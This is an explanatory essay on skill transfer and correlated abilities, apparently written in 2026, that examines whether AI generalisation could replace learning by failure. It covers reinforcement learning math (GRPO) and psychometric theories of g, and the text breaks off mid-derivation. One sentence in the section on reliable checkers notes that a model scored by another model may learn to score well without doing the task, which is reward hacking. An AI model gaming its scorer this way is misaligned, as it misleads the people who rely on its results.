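# Correlated skills and transfer: how far generalisation can replace learning by failure

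## Why learning involves failure and how generalisation might avoid it

Transfer of learning is the effect that practising one task has on how well or how fast a learner manages another. Someone who plays the piano usually picks up the organ faster than a beginner does, and an AI model trained on mathematics may also get better at programming. Psychologists have studied transfer in people for more than a century, and AI researchers now study it in language models, the programs behind chatbots. A neighbouring field studies correlated abilities. People who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others, and AI models show a similar pattern. Together, the two fields suggest that a learner with enough skills might succeed at a task it has never tried, without the failures that learning normally involves. How far this can go matters most where failures have serious consequences.

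### An argument about mistakes

On 30 January 2025 a writer using the name juggins published a post, *Superintelligent AI will make mistakes*, which puts failure at the centre of the matter. A superintelligent system is a hypothetical AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, and it is easy to imagine one carrying out entirely new plans without a slip. juggins argues that it would slip, in six steps:

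1. Intelligence is generalised knowing-how, meaning the ability to get things done across many kinds of task.
2. Knowing-how comes from practice.
3. Practice involves failure.
4. There is always a harder task, however much a learner has already mastered.
5. Strong generalisation could spare a learner many of these failures, because skills are correlated and learning some makes others easier.
6. Generalisation will nonetheless be imperfect, so some failures remain.

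The first four steps imply that any system which keeps taking on harder tasks will keep failing at some of them. Step 5 describes a way to avoid these failures, and step 6 partly rules it out. How far it does so matters, since a system that fails at one new task in ten is very different from one that fails at one in a billion. juggins does not find the conclusion reassuring, because such a system could accidentally do great damage through errors that people would be unable to recognise.

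### Knowing how and knowing that

Step 1 relies on a distinction that the philosopher Gilbert Ryle made famous in 1949. Knowing-that is knowledge of facts, such as that Turin is in Italy, while knowing-how is the kind of knowledge a person has who can swim or play the piano. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* gives the example of a swimming instructor who points at a swimmer and truthfully tells a pupil that this is a way the pupil could swim too. The pupil believes it, but might still drown if thrown into the pool. Ryle thought that people also acquire the two kinds of knowledge differently: "Truths can be imparted, procedures can only be inculcated." His opponents, the intellectualists, reply that knowing how to swim is knowing a fact, but one that the swimmer must grasp in a practical way and not merely by watching. Even on their view, the practical grasp can take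 time and practice to build, so juggins need not take a side.

Facts still shorten the way. juggins accepts this, but holds that most theoretical knowledge began with somebody trying things and writing down what happened. A book then passes on the results of other people's failures, and for a task that is new to everyone nobody has written the book. (Whether practice is necessary even then is in dispute.)

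Researchers mostly measure know-how by counting successes. They treat a skill as the ability to complete a given kind of task, and the success rate as evidence of that ability. Philosophers use a finer notion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case in which Susie tries to annoy Joe by smoking. The smoke does not bother him, but her unconscious tapping on the cigarette packet does. Susie succeeds whenever she tries, so by a count of successes she has the skill, yet intuitively she does not know how to annoy Joe.

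Learning to walk is an everyday example of steps 2 and 3. Toddlers take about 9,000 steps a day while they are becoming skilled walkers, according to *Daily Quantity of Infant Leg Movement*. *How do novice and improver walkers move in their home environments?* used videos of infants at home to compare beginners with more experienced walkers. The experienced walkers fell less often, stepped faster and spent less time with both feet on the ground, but they did not stop less often. Because the infants were at different stages, growth may explain some of the difference along with practice.

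### How a network learns from its errors

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights, and training changes them to reduce the function's errors. Large language models have hundreds of billions of weights, but one weight is enough to show how training works.

Take a network that multiplies its input by one weight, *w*, and a training example in which the input is 2 and the right answer is 6. Suppose *w* starts at 1. The output is then 2, which is 4 too low. The training procedure squares this error, works out how the squared error would change if *w* changed slightly, and moves *w* a small step in the direction that reduces it:

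new *w* = old *w* − learning rate × 2 × input × (output − right answer)

With a learning rate of 0.05, the new weight is 1 − 0.05 × 2 × 2 × (−4) = 1.8. The output rises to 3.6, which is 2.4 too low. The next step raises *w* to 2.28 and cuts the shortfall to 1.44. Each step leaves 60% of the previous error, so after ten steps the output is about 5.98.

The corrections shrink along with the error, so a network that already gives exactly the right answer learns nothing more from the example. The weight applies to every input, including those not seen in training. Given a 5, this network returns about 14.9. If the rule behind the example was "multiply by three", that is very nearly right, and the network has generalised, meaning it performs well on a case it wasn't trained on. But the example fits the rule "square the number and add two" equally well, since that also turns 2 into 6. Under that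 rule the right answer for 5 is 27, and the network is badly wrong.

Supervised fine-tuning applies the same kind of correction to an existing language model. Trainers collect example answers, and the procedure adjusts the weights so that the model assigns higher probability to the words in those examples. Each error is small, consisting of too little probability on the next word, and the answers the model learns to imitate are normally successful. Any failed attempts at finding those answers were made earlier by whoever produced them.

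### Failing where failure is cheap

Reinforcement learning (RL) is training by trial and error. The model makes attempts, a person or a program scores them, and the procedure makes better-scoring behaviour more likely. Mathematics and programming suit it well because a computer can do the scoring. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero this way. For mathematics, a program compared the model's final answer with the known one; for code, the system used a compiler to run the model's program against test cases. The model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions per training step, for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts in total. The wrong attempts used some computing time but harmed no one. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school pupils, rose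 from 15.6% to 77.9%.

DeepSeek left out supervised fine-tuning for this model. Its researchers suspected that human-written solutions would limit the model, since people often omit the checking and second thoughts that went into an answer.

The learning rule, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares a model's attempts at the same question. It subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score, then divides the result by the group's standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are. If two attempts out of eight are right and score 1, while the other six score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right attempt therefore gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training then makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight attempts are wrong, or all eight are right, every score equals the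 average, so every result is zero and the model learns nothing.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out exactly how much a group teaches. When *k* attempts out of *G* are right, the update is the contrast between the right and the wrong attempts, multiplied by

√(*k*(*G* − *k*)) / *G*

For eight attempts, this multiplier is 0 when all are right or all are wrong, about 0.33 when one is right, and a maximum of 0.5 when four are right. On Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded success rates, they calculate that 44% of groups of eight attempts would be entirely right or entirely wrong, so the model would learn nothing from them.

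In this kind of training, a model thus learns from both failure and success, and on hard tasks success is rarer. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the average number of attempts a model needs to produce at least one of each: 1/(*p*(1 − *p*)) − 1, where *p* is its chance of success. That is three attempts at 50%, about ten at 10% and about a hundred at 1%, and the number grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. The training system in *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, discards questions on which a group of attempts is all right or all wrong, and keeps sampling until it has a full batch of questions with mixed results. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 42% to 50% when the developers added this filter to their other changes.

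Even learning by trial and error depends on generalisation, because a model cannot start learning this way on a task where it never succeeds. Its first successes have to come from earlier learning. DeepSeek's model could already solve 15.6% of the AIME problems when its RL began. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes the model's ability to produce plausible attempts to the large amount of mathematics and code in the web pages and books used for its original training.

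The most useful share of failures varies with the task and the learning rule. In *The Eighty Five Percent Rule for optimal learning*, Wilson, Shenhav and colleagues (2019) studied learners that sort items into two classes and correct themselves in small steps, as the one-weight network did. For a broad class of these learners, learning is fastest when about 85% of the answers are right. GRPO gets its strongest signal when half the answers are right.

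Learning from many failures also requires a reliable checker. *DeepSeek-R1* gives writing as an example of a task for which one is hard to build. If another model does the scoring, the model in training may find ways to score well without doing the task well. Slow checks are also an obstacle. In early 2025, DeepSeek had done little RL on software engineering because each evaluation took so long. Nobody can attempt some other tasks, such as giving a new drug to patients, without risking harm. A learner cannot work through five million wrong answers on these tasks, so step 5 of juggins's argument would be most useful there.

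### What a correlation measures

Step 5 concerns unpractised tasks, those the learner has not trained on, either directly or through close copies. Close copies matter for language models because a model has in effect practised a test question if its training text contained a near-duplicate. Generalisation is good performance on an unpractised task. Transfer occurs when practising one task causes a change in the learner's performance, or speed of learning, on another.

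Researchers compare AI models by scoring them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks such as the 2024 AIME used above. A correlation, *r*, measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, such as many models' scores on two benchmarks or many pupils' marks in two school subjects. Calculating *r* for the pupils involves expressing each mark as a number of standard deviations above or below the subject's average, multiplying each pupil's two numbers together and averaging the products. The result is 1 when every pupil's two numbers are equal, 0 when high marks in one subject go with neither high nor low marks in the other, and −1 when every pupil's two numbers are equal in size but opposite in sign. All other values fall between −1 and 1.

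In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman found a correlation of about 0.67 between schoolchildren's marks in French and in English. The share of variance that two subjects have in common is the square of their correlation, so French and English shared about 45% (0.67 × 0.67), not 67%. Variance is the average squared distance of the marks from their mean. It is also the average squared error from guessing the class average in English for every pupil. Guessing from the French marks instead, with the best straight-line rule, reduces that figure by about 45%. The French marks do not predict the other 55% of the variation in English.

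This calculation describes how marks correlate across a set of pupils, and it includes no record of anyone practising. Step 5, however, is about what happens when one learner who has mastered some skills meets a new task. We therefore need to ask why skills correlate, whether training one skill improves another, and what the learner's other skills do not determine when the correlation is below 1.

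## Correlated skills are not the same as transferable skills

If people who write well also tend to be good at mathematics, the two skills are correlated across a group. Transfer would mean that becoming a better writer improves a person's mathematics. Correlation and transfer are easy to confuse, but either can exist without the other. Step 5 of juggins's argument depends on transfer.

### One shared factor

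Psychologists often describe a set of correlated tests with a one-factor model, which splits each score into two parts:

score = loading × *g* + specific part

Here *g*, the general factor, is a single number for each person that contributes to all of that person's scores. A test's loading is its correlation with *g*. The specific part covers whatever affects that test alone, such as a knack for its questions or luck on the day. Scores and *g* are measured in standard deviations from the average, and the specific parts are uncorrelated with *g* and with one another.

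Suppose tests A and B both have a loading of 0.74 on *g*. The correlation between them is the average product of people's two scores. Every term that contains a specific part averages to zero, which leaves 0.74 × 0.74 × the average of *g*². That average is 1, so the correlation is about 0.55. Although *g* accounts for 55% of the variance on each test, a score on A predicts only about 30% of the variance in B (0.55 squared), because A is an imperfect measure of *g*.

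The same model gives quite different answers to three questions about B:

| Situation | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| One person scores a standard deviation higher on A than another | 1 higher | 0.55 higher, on average |
| Practice raises only the specific part of A, by enough to add one standard deviation to the score | rises by 1 | no change |
| Something raises *g* by one standard deviation | rises by 0.74 | rises by 0.74 |

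We therefore cannot predict how a course in A will affect B from the correlation of 0.55 alone. A course that adds a standard deviation to A will add nothing to B if it improves only the specific part of A, but a full standard deviation if it works only by raising *g*. Some of the rival explanations of the correlation imply that *g* only summarises the scores and does not cause them, in which case there may be no *g* for a course to raise.

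Researchers can test the bottom row of the table. Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015), in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, reasoned that if schooling raises *g*, it should raise every mental ability in proportion to that ability's loading on *g*. They had data on 1,091 people born in 1936 who took ten tests at about 70, most of whom had also taken an intelligence test at 11. Scores on all ten tests correlated positively with one another. After allowing for the score at 11, however, the best-fitting model had no link from education to *g*, only small direct links to seven of the ten tests. The length of schooling was not randomly assigned, so other differences between these people may explain part of the result. But it is what we would expect if schooling had improved several particular skills without changing *g*.

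### The person who drills IQ tests

People tend to score higher on IQ tests when they retake them. In *Investigating retest effects in cognitive ability tests* (Pallentin, Rummel and Danner, 2026), 203 people were tested in three sessions and gained about ten IQ points (two thirds of a standard deviation) from each session to the next. *Different Perspectives on Retest Effects in the Context of Spatial Thinking* lists three common explanations for such gains: the ability itself has grown, people have learned tricks for that kind of test, or they have become familiar with the material. Only growth in the ability gives much reason to expect better results on other tasks.

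Almost half of the average gain from retaking a test is specific to the questions on it. According to *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation*, a review of software that writes test questions, people gain about 0.4 standard deviations on average when they retake an identical test, and a little over 0.2 when they take an alternative version.

Estrada, Ferrer and colleagues (2015), in *A general factor of intelligence fails to account for changes*, looked directly for a rise in *g*. They gave 477 psychology students the odd-numbered questions from four intelligence tests, then the even-numbered questions four weeks later. Scores rose by the same amount whether the students had spent the weeks between on memory exercises, on speed exercises or on neither. If a rise in *g* had produced the gains, each test's gain would have been proportional to its loading on *g*. The abstract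 reasoning test had a loading 93% as large as that of the spatial relations test, so its score should have risen 93% as much. Instead, spatial relations rose by about 2.9 points and abstract reasoning by about 0.2. A difference in difficulty between the two halves of a test could explain some of that gap, but it would have to be large to explain all of it.

te Nijenhuis, van Vianen and van der Flier (2007) had already reported a more extreme pattern across 64 studies, in which the tests with the highest loadings showed the smallest gains. They concluded that the gains had nothing to do with *g*, and that this was why they did not carry over to other tests. Critics have questioned their statistical method, as Estrada and colleagues point out, so the later experiment is the better evidence.

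Practising a test can also weaken the correlation that made it informative. Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues (2020), in *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures*, had 101 young adults practise a set of mental tasks on about 100 days, including working-memory tasks, which involve holding information in mind while changing it. At the start, ability on the working-memory tasks correlated between 0.82 and 0.96 with reasoning on a separate paper test, depending on how fast the material appeared. By the end, the correlations were between 0.50 and 0.68, though the drop at the fastest speed was small enough to be due to chance. Anyone who used the original correlation to judge a practised person's reasoning would therefore have been too confident.

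### Transfer that leaves no correlation

Skills can also transfer without being correlated. Suppose every pupil in a school practises A for exactly 100 hours, and this raises each pupil's score on B by ten points. A correlation depends only on how far scores are from their average, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change it. If the pupils' scores on A differ only for reasons that don't affect B, such as who slept badly before the A test, the correlation is zero. A comparison with a school that never taught A would show the full ten-point gain.

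Sometimes nearly everyone improves together. Pallentin and colleagues found that people did not differ significantly in how fast their overall scores improved. In the study by Estrada and colleagues, students kept almost the same order on *g*, with correlations of 0.98 to 1 between the first and second sessions, even though the average scores changed.

The same difficulty arises with whole generations. Average IQ scores in developed countries rose by roughly three points a decade over the twentieth century, and psychologists disagree about whether *g* rose with them. Some have tried to settle this by checking whether the correlations between subtests stayed stable. Giangrande, Womack and colleagues (2026), in *To g or Not to g?*, warn against this because those correlations also depend on the loadings and on how much the specific parts vary. They instead compared the gains with the loadings,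 using tests taken by 1,187 American children between 1957 and 1999. The gains were not strictly proportional to the loadings. Scores on verbal subtests rose less than their loadings would predict, and scores on performance subtests, such as arranging blocks into patterns, rose more.

A correlation across people can have the opposite sign from the correlation within each person. People who answer quickly on mental tests also tend to answer accurately, but a given person who hurries usually makes more mistakes. Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues (2013), in *Simpson's paradox in psychological science*, use this as a well-established example of such a reversal. We also can't infer much about the correlation within each person from the pattern across people. In invented data from *Repeated Measures Correlation*, the same overall trend occurs whether the correlation within each person is −1, 0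 or 1.

### Two skills that improve together

Following one learner over time does not by itself show whether one skill transfers to another. Consider a child whose school teaches both reading and arithmetic every year. Her scores in both subjects climb from age six to age eleven, so they are almost perfectly correlated across those years, and they would be even if no reading lesson had ever helped her with arithmetic. To find out whether reading lessons help, someone would have to change the amount of reading practice, keep the arithmetic lessons the same, and see whether the arithmetic scores changed.

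The school timetable is a common cause, but a common cause is only one possible explanation for a correlation. *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* gives seven explanations for a correlation of 0.34 between marital discord and antisocial behaviour. Either may lead to the other, directly or indirectly; they may influence each other, directly or indirectly; or a third factor may produce both. The paper also objects to the usual assumption that exactly one of the seven must be right. With skills, too, reading might help one child's arithmetic but not another's.

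Schmiedek and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of the two kinds of correlation. They calculated how nine tasks correlated across their 101 participants, and then across days for each participant separately. The general factor was much less prominent within people than between them, and the pattern varied from one person to the next. They expect such a mismatch because some influences, such as genes, differ between people but stay the same from day to day, while others, such as the weather, change from day to day but are much the same for everyone in a town. A general factor across people is therefore weak evidence that each person has a single general ability that goes up and down. Kievit and colleagues describe simulations in which every member of a population varies over time along two, three or four dimensions, yet a one-factor model fits the population adequately.

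Even the day-to-day correlations don't measure transfer, because a good night's sleep might improve both memory and speed the next morning without either having helped the other.

### Direction, sample and speed

The correlation between two skills is the same in both directions, but transfer can be stronger in one direction than the other. A child who can add can work out 3 × 4 as 4 + 4 + 4, but a child who has learned the times tables by rote may be no better at adding. A single correlation between the two skills could not reveal that difference.

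A correlation also depends on who is in the sample. Suppose A and B correlate at 0.55 in the general population, with scores that follow a bell curve, and a university admits only the top tenth on A. Among its students the correlation is about 0.26, even though selection hasn't changed how any of them learns. Statisticians call this range restriction. The students differ less on A than the general population does, so A explains less of how they differ on B.

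With AI models, the danger is more often that the sample is too varied. Suppose there are two generations of models, equal in number, with no correlation between coding and mathematics inside either generation. The newer models score two standard deviations higher on both subjects, perhaps because their developers used more data of every sort. The correlation across all the models is then 0.5. Even if the correlation inside each generation were −0.3, the pooled figure would be 0.35. This sort of reversal is called Simpson's paradox. Kievit and colleagues cite a simulation in which full reversals occurred in only 1.67% of random tables of three yes-or-no variables. But a pooled correlation can mislead even without a reversal. In the first example, the scores give a developer no evidence that teaching a model to code will improve its mathematics, despite the correlation of 0.5.

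Transfer may also appear as faster learning, which a single test would miss. A pianist who takes up the organ might do no better with the pedals on the first day than a complete beginner, but master them in twenty lessons where the beginner needs sixty. Transfer would then have spared the pianist forty lessons and the wrong notes played in them. To detect this, researchers have to test people repeatedly as they learn, but most correlations between skills come from tests that people took once.

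### From good writers to good mathematicians

Good writers are usually good at mathematics, but it doesn't follow that learning one skill makes the other easier. A college can use the correlation to guess an applicant's mathematics mark from her essays, as long as she resembles the people it was measured in. To conclude that an essay course would help her with mathematics, the college must also assume that the course would change something she uses when doing or learning mathematics.

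That premise could well be true. Writing essays might train people to notice when one sentence doesn't follow from the last, which is also useful in a proof. But perhaps good writers and good mathematicians mostly come from the same quiet homes and well-staffed schools, which an essay course doesn't provide. Both explanations fit the original observation equally well. An experiment could distinguish them by randomly assigning learners to either the writing course or an unrelated activity, then comparing how well the two groups did at mathematics and how quickly they picked up new topics. The premise would also have to hold in the other direction for learning mathematics to make writing easier.

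The difference between correlated and transferable skills matters even when the only aim is to predict whether a learner will succeed at a task it hasn't practised. An AI model that does well on many benchmarks will probably do well on a new one if it acquired its skills in much the same way as the models in which the correlation was found. But if its developers raised its scores by training it on questions very like those in the benchmarks, its scores, like those of the woman who drilled IQ tests, are a poor guide to how often it will fail at something new.

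## Why human abilities are correlated

Whether a correlation between two skills is a reason to expect transfer depends on what caused the correlation. Psychologists have argued since 1904 about why human abilities correlate. Their main explanations imply very different amounts of transfer, even where they fit the same test scores equally well.

### Marks at a preparatory school

Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, used examination results in four subjects from a preparatory school for boys. "English" covered all the lessons taught in that language, including history, geography and scripture. He also measured how small a difference in pitch each boy could hear, and obtained a ranking of the boys' musical talent. He adjusted the school results for age. For pitch he left out the 11 boys, of 33, who were not learning music, since lessons sharpen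 the ear. Every pair of abilities correlated positively:

| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

Scores on many different ability tests all correlate positively with one another, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) reports that the pattern appears in a variety of populations and does not depend on the exact nature of the tasks.

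Spearman was more struck by the order in the table. With one exception, the correlations never rise down a column or to the right along a row. A single general ability would explain this. In the one-factor model, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, so any two columns should be in a constant ratio. Classics correlates with English, mathematics, pitch and music at 0.78, 0.70, 0.66 and 0.63, and French at 0.67, 0.67, 0.65 and 0.57. The ratios of the Classics figures to the French ones are 1.16, 1.04, 1.02 and 1.11, which is close to constant for such a small school.

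He also argued that dissimilar activities have nothing in common except this general ability. Errors of measurement weaken correlations, so he estimated the error-free correlation by dividing the observed one by √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other), where reliability is how well repeated measurements agree. To check the formula, he had a man and a woman shoot at the same series of numbered bands on a target. Their hits correlated at 0.52, while the man's rounds correlated with each other at 0.74 and the woman's at 0.36. The corrected correlation is 0.52 / √(0.74 × 0.36), or about 1, as expected when both had aimed at the same bands.

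Among 24 village schoolchildren, estimates of intelligence correlated with tests of hearing, sight and weight judgement at 0.38 on average. Spearman's formula for correcting measurement error raised this to roughly 1, and he concluded that the same general ability underlies both intelligence and the senses. The result is sensitive to the average correlation among the sensory tests, which he put at 0.25. A value of 0.35 would have given a corrected correlation of 0.87.

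Spearman allowed that closely related subjects could share something more. At the preparatory school, two Latin exercises had an element in common that two French exercises lacked, and vice versa. Results from Columbia University fitted his pattern less well, which he attributed to students concentrating on chosen subjects. He thought that researchers who wanted to see how abilities naturally go together had to study pupils on roughly equal terms in every subject.

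### What a single number is good for

In modern test batteries, the general factor usually accounts for 40 to 50% of the variance. If every test had the same loading, any two tests would correlate at 0.4 to 0.5.

Correlations of this size make a single word such as "intelligence" useful. Suppose every pair of tests correlates at 0.45. One test then predicts about 20% of the variance in another, but the average of ten tests predicts 40% of the variance in an eleventh, because the peculiarities of the ten partly cancel out. That average would therefore help someone guess how well a stranger would do on an unfamiliar test. Adding more tests would help only a little, since they can't predict more than 45% of the variance. The rest depends on things the other tests don't measure. Spearman noted, for example, that the best musician in the preparatory school was far from the top academically.

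*g* could be a good summary of people's abilities without being a cause of them. *A Gaggle of g's* (Tredoux, 2025), a defence of Spearman, quotes Spearman's main critic, Godfrey Thomson, who wrote in 1950 that factors might have no more reality than "an index of the cost of living". Such an index is useful for setting wages, but it doesn't make bread more expensive. Van der Maas and colleagues accept using *g* to make predictions, as long as nobody assumes that it corresponds to a single process or capacity in the mind. If *g* is only a summary, improving one skill will raise it a little, as a rise in the price of bread raises the index, without necessarily improving other skills.

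### Whether a general factor is inevitable

Some critics go further and argue that a general factor will appear in any set of positively correlated tests, so finding one is not a discovery. This is nearly always true with three tests. *The Factorial Analysis of Human Ability* (Thomson, 1951) includes the heading "Any three tests define a 'g'". Three tests have three correlations, and a one-factor model has three loadings that can be adjusted to match them. For example, correlations of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 give loadings of 0.87, 0.69 and 0.58, which reproduce the correlations exactly, apart from rounding.

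A statistician can always compute the weighted total of several test scores that captures the most variance. If all the correlations are positive, every test gets a positive weight, and the total looks like a general ability. Suppose two vocabulary tests correlate at 0.8, two jigsaw tests also correlate at 0.8, and each vocabulary test correlates with each jigsaw test at only 0.1. The weighted total then captures 50% of the variance, as much as *g* does in a good modern battery, even though the people tested have two nearly separate abilities.

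But a one-factor model would not fit those four tests. It requires the vocabulary correlation times the jigsaw correlation to equal the product of two of the cross-correlations, whereas 0.8 × 0.8 is 0.64 and 0.1 × 0.1 is 0.01. Spearman's evidence was that real scores came close to passing this kind of check. Positive correlations alone don't guarantee that, and no theorem guarantees that the correlations will be positive. However, modern test batteries need several narrower factors, such as verbal and spatial ability, underneath the general one, and passing the check is weaker evidence for a single cause than Spearman supposed.

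### One common cause

Spearman's explanation is the simplest: people differ in a single quantity that every mental task draws on to some degree, so whoever has more of it tends to do better at everything. In 1904 he left its nature open, and even wrote of a common "Function (or group of Functions)". He later proposed that it was a kind of mental energy. Other candidates include the speed of information processing, working memory, brain size and the efficiency of nerve cells.

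The main objection to a single common cause is that nobody has found it after a century. Van der Maas and colleagues accept that several of the candidates play a major part in intelligence, but none has been generally accepted as the single cause. A defender can reply that scientists often infer a cause before they identify it, and that this one explains many correlations with few parameters. Ten tests have 45 correlations between them, and the model has to account for all 45 with ten loadings. This would be a strong argument if no other explanation could produce the same pattern.

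### Many small shared elements

Thomson (1916) produced the pattern with dice in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*. Spearman had argued that, without a general factor, tests could correlate only in separate clusters, such as memory tests that had nothing in common with sensory tests, and the orderly table would disappear. Thomson saw that this argument assumed the clusters never overlapped. A test might share one element with some tests and a different element with others.

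He invented ten "tests", each of which was the total of a certain set of dice. To score one imaginary boy on all ten, he threw 145 dice. Of these, 109 counted towards one test each. The other 36 counted towards several, mostly two, three or four, and none towards more than five. There was therefore nothing that all ten tests shared. The expected correlation between two tests is

*r* = dice in common / √(dice in the first test × dice in the second)

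One test used 20 dice and another used 21, with five in common, so they should correlate at 5 / √(20 × 21), or 0.24. Thomson calculated all 45 correlations this way. They formed an orderly table that differed by only 0.016 on average from one with a true general factor, and he estimated that it would take more than a thousand boys to tell the two apart. He and his students then threw the dice for 36 boys and applied Spearman's criterion, which should equal 1 if a general factor is present. The result was 1.04, and a stricter version gave 1.01.

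Spearman objected that Thomson had arranged the overlaps on purpose. Thomson agreed, but replied that this didn't matter because the criterion could not distinguish his arrangement from a general factor. He added that general ability might still exist. In his later theory, he dropped the arrangement and proposed that the mind contains a great many small elements, which he called bonds, and that each test draws a random sample of them, larger for some tests than for others. The bonds could be inherited genes, pieces of information, practised skills or "little habits of thought". Two tests correlate because their samples overlap by chance.

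van der Maas and colleagues list three difficulties for this theory, which the psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck had raised:

- Some very narrow tests have high loadings, although one would expect them to sample few elements.
- Repeating a string of digits forwards and repeating it backwards seem to need almost the same elements, yet they correlate only modestly, while some tests that look unrelated correlate highly.
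- Brain damage sometimes destroys one ability and spares the rest, whereas the loss of shared elements ought to impair many.

A defender of the sampling theory can answer the first two by saying that a test's appearance is a poor guide to what it samples. But then nobody can say in advance which tests should correlate. Jensen thought the theory too vague to refute directly.

Tredoux makes a different objection, to Thomson's later claim that chance alone would produce an orderly table of correlations from almost any mix of causes. Tredoux argues that this happens only if the elements can help with every test and each test draws a fixed proportion of them. The elements are then small pieces of general ability, so Thomson has assumed what he set out to explain. This is a fair objection to the later claim, but it doesn't undermine Thomson's 1916 result. *Measuring mental capacity* fits a modern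 version of Thomson's model to test scores and finds it statistically indistinguishable from Spearman's, though the two describe the brain very differently. The difference matters for transfer because practice might improve some of a thousand elements and leave the others unchanged, but it can't improve only part of a single quantity.

### Abilities that help each other grow

A third possibility is that abilities start out unrelated and become correlated because each helps the others develop. A child with a better short-term memory can learn better strategies, for example, and better strategies let her use her memory more efficiently. van der Maas and colleagues call this mutualism, a term from biology for species that benefit each other. They adapted an equation that ecologists use for animal populations:

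growth rate of *x*ᵢ = *aᵢxᵢ*(1 − *xᵢ*/*Kᵢ*) + *aᵢxᵢ*(Σ *Mᵢⱼxⱼ*)/*Kᵢ*

Here *x*ᵢ is one person's level of ability *i*, *a*ᵢ sets how fast it grows, and *K*ᵢ is the limit it would reach by itself. The first term makes growth fast at first and then slows it to a halt at *K*ᵢ. The second term adds the help from the person's other abilities, where *M*ᵢⱼ, the coupling, is how much ability *j* helps ability *i*. Growth stops when the two terms cancel, at

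*x*ᵢ = *K*ᵢ + Σ *Mᵢⱼxⱼ*

Each ability therefore ends up above its own limit by an amount that depends on the other abilities. The starting levels and growth speeds do not affect the final levels. This could explain why a classic study found almost no correlation between test performance in the first three years of life and performance at 18.

The researchers simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each. The limits on these abilities were independent, so people with a high limit for memory were no more likely to have a high limit for language. The abilities were uncorrelated when all the couplings were zero. When every coupling was 0.05, the correlations were about 0.5 and a one-factor model fitted well, although the simulation contained no general factor. A third version, with no couplings but limits that correlated at 0.5, gave nearly the same result.

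Mutualism also explains the effects of brain damage better than sampling does. Short-term memory may be essential while someone is learning a skill but unnecessary once the skill is automatic. An injury could then destroy one and spare the other, even though the two correlate across people. In this case, transfer takes the form of easier learning.

One objection is that the model is too flexible. Sixteen abilities have 240 possible couplings but only 120 correlations, so a researcher free to choose every coupling could fit almost anything. Van der Maas and colleagues reply that a single value for all the couplings is enough to produce a positive manifold, that many couplings can be zero or negative, and that experiments could establish individual ones. Another difficulty is that tests with higher loadings tend to be more heritable. The model reproduces this only if the genetic influences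 on different limits are themselves slightly correlated, which brings back a little of the common cause it was meant to replace. Van der Maas and colleagues answer that correlations below 0.1 are enough.

They also say that some findings would count against their account, such as a strong general factor in infancy or a measurable quantity that correlated perfectly with *g*. They think a full explanation may need to combine a common cause, sampling and mutualism.

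### A pool of shared processes

Kovacs and Conway (2016), in *Process Overlap Theory*, returned to sampling, but replaced Thomson's unspecified elements with processes from research on working memory. Some of these are domain-general, meaning that people use them on verbal, numerical and spatial questions alike. They belong to executive attention, the control of what one keeps in mind and what one ignores. Other processes are specific to one kind of material. For example, mental arithmetic and mentally rotating a shape both require holding intermediate results in mind, but only arithmetic also requires knowing some number facts.

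Burgoyne (2022) explains that the domain-general processes make all tests correlate, while the specific ones make similar tests cluster together, producing the narrower factors needed to describe scores on modern test batteries. The theory also avoids a weakness of random sampling, because a test that looks narrow can have a high loading if it demands a lot of attention. It can explain, too, why different kinds of ability share more variance among people with low scores. A lapse of attention can spoil any question, whatever else the person knows, so when attention is weak it determines the result on every kind of test.

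Kovacs and Conway (2019) interpret IQ as an index of specific abilities, much as the cost of living is an index of prices, rather than as a reflection of an underlying general ability. They simulated scores without any single general ability, and a model with a general factor at the top still fitted them. Extracting *g* from a set of scores therefore does not prove that *g* caused them.

One objection is that a pool of processes used by every test is *g* under another name. *A g Theorist on Why Kovacs and Conway's Process Overlap Theory Amplifies* (2016) takes this view and treats the theory as a development of *g* theory, not a rival to it. The reply is that the pool has separate parts. If attention consists of several processes, a person can be strong in one and weak in another, and practice could improve one without improving the rest. *Getting Spearman off the Skyhook*, another commentary,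 questions whether processes that psychologists infer from mental tests correspond to processes in the brain and whether they can serve as an explanation, which is harder to answer with test scores alone.

### One correlation, three amounts of transfer

If two tests, A and B, correlate at 0.55, a little above the usual figure, three of these explanations can reproduce the correlation exactly. We can then raise A by one standard deviation in each model and see how many standard deviations B changes.

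**Common cause.** This is the earlier one-factor example, with loadings of 0.74. Practice that improves only what is specific to A leaves B unchanged.

In the sampling model, the mind has 100 elements, and tests A and B each draw 55 of them at random. Each element of A has a 55% chance of also being in B, so the tests share about 30, and the dice formula gives a correlation of 30 / √(55 × 55), or about 0.55. Suppose practice improves each of A's 55 elements by one point. A's total rises by 55 points and B's by about 30, so B gains about 0.55 points for each point A gains.

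**Mutualism.** There are only two skills, and each helps the other with a coupling of *m*. Their final levels are

A = *K*_A + *m*B and B = *K*_B + *m*A

Solving the pair gives

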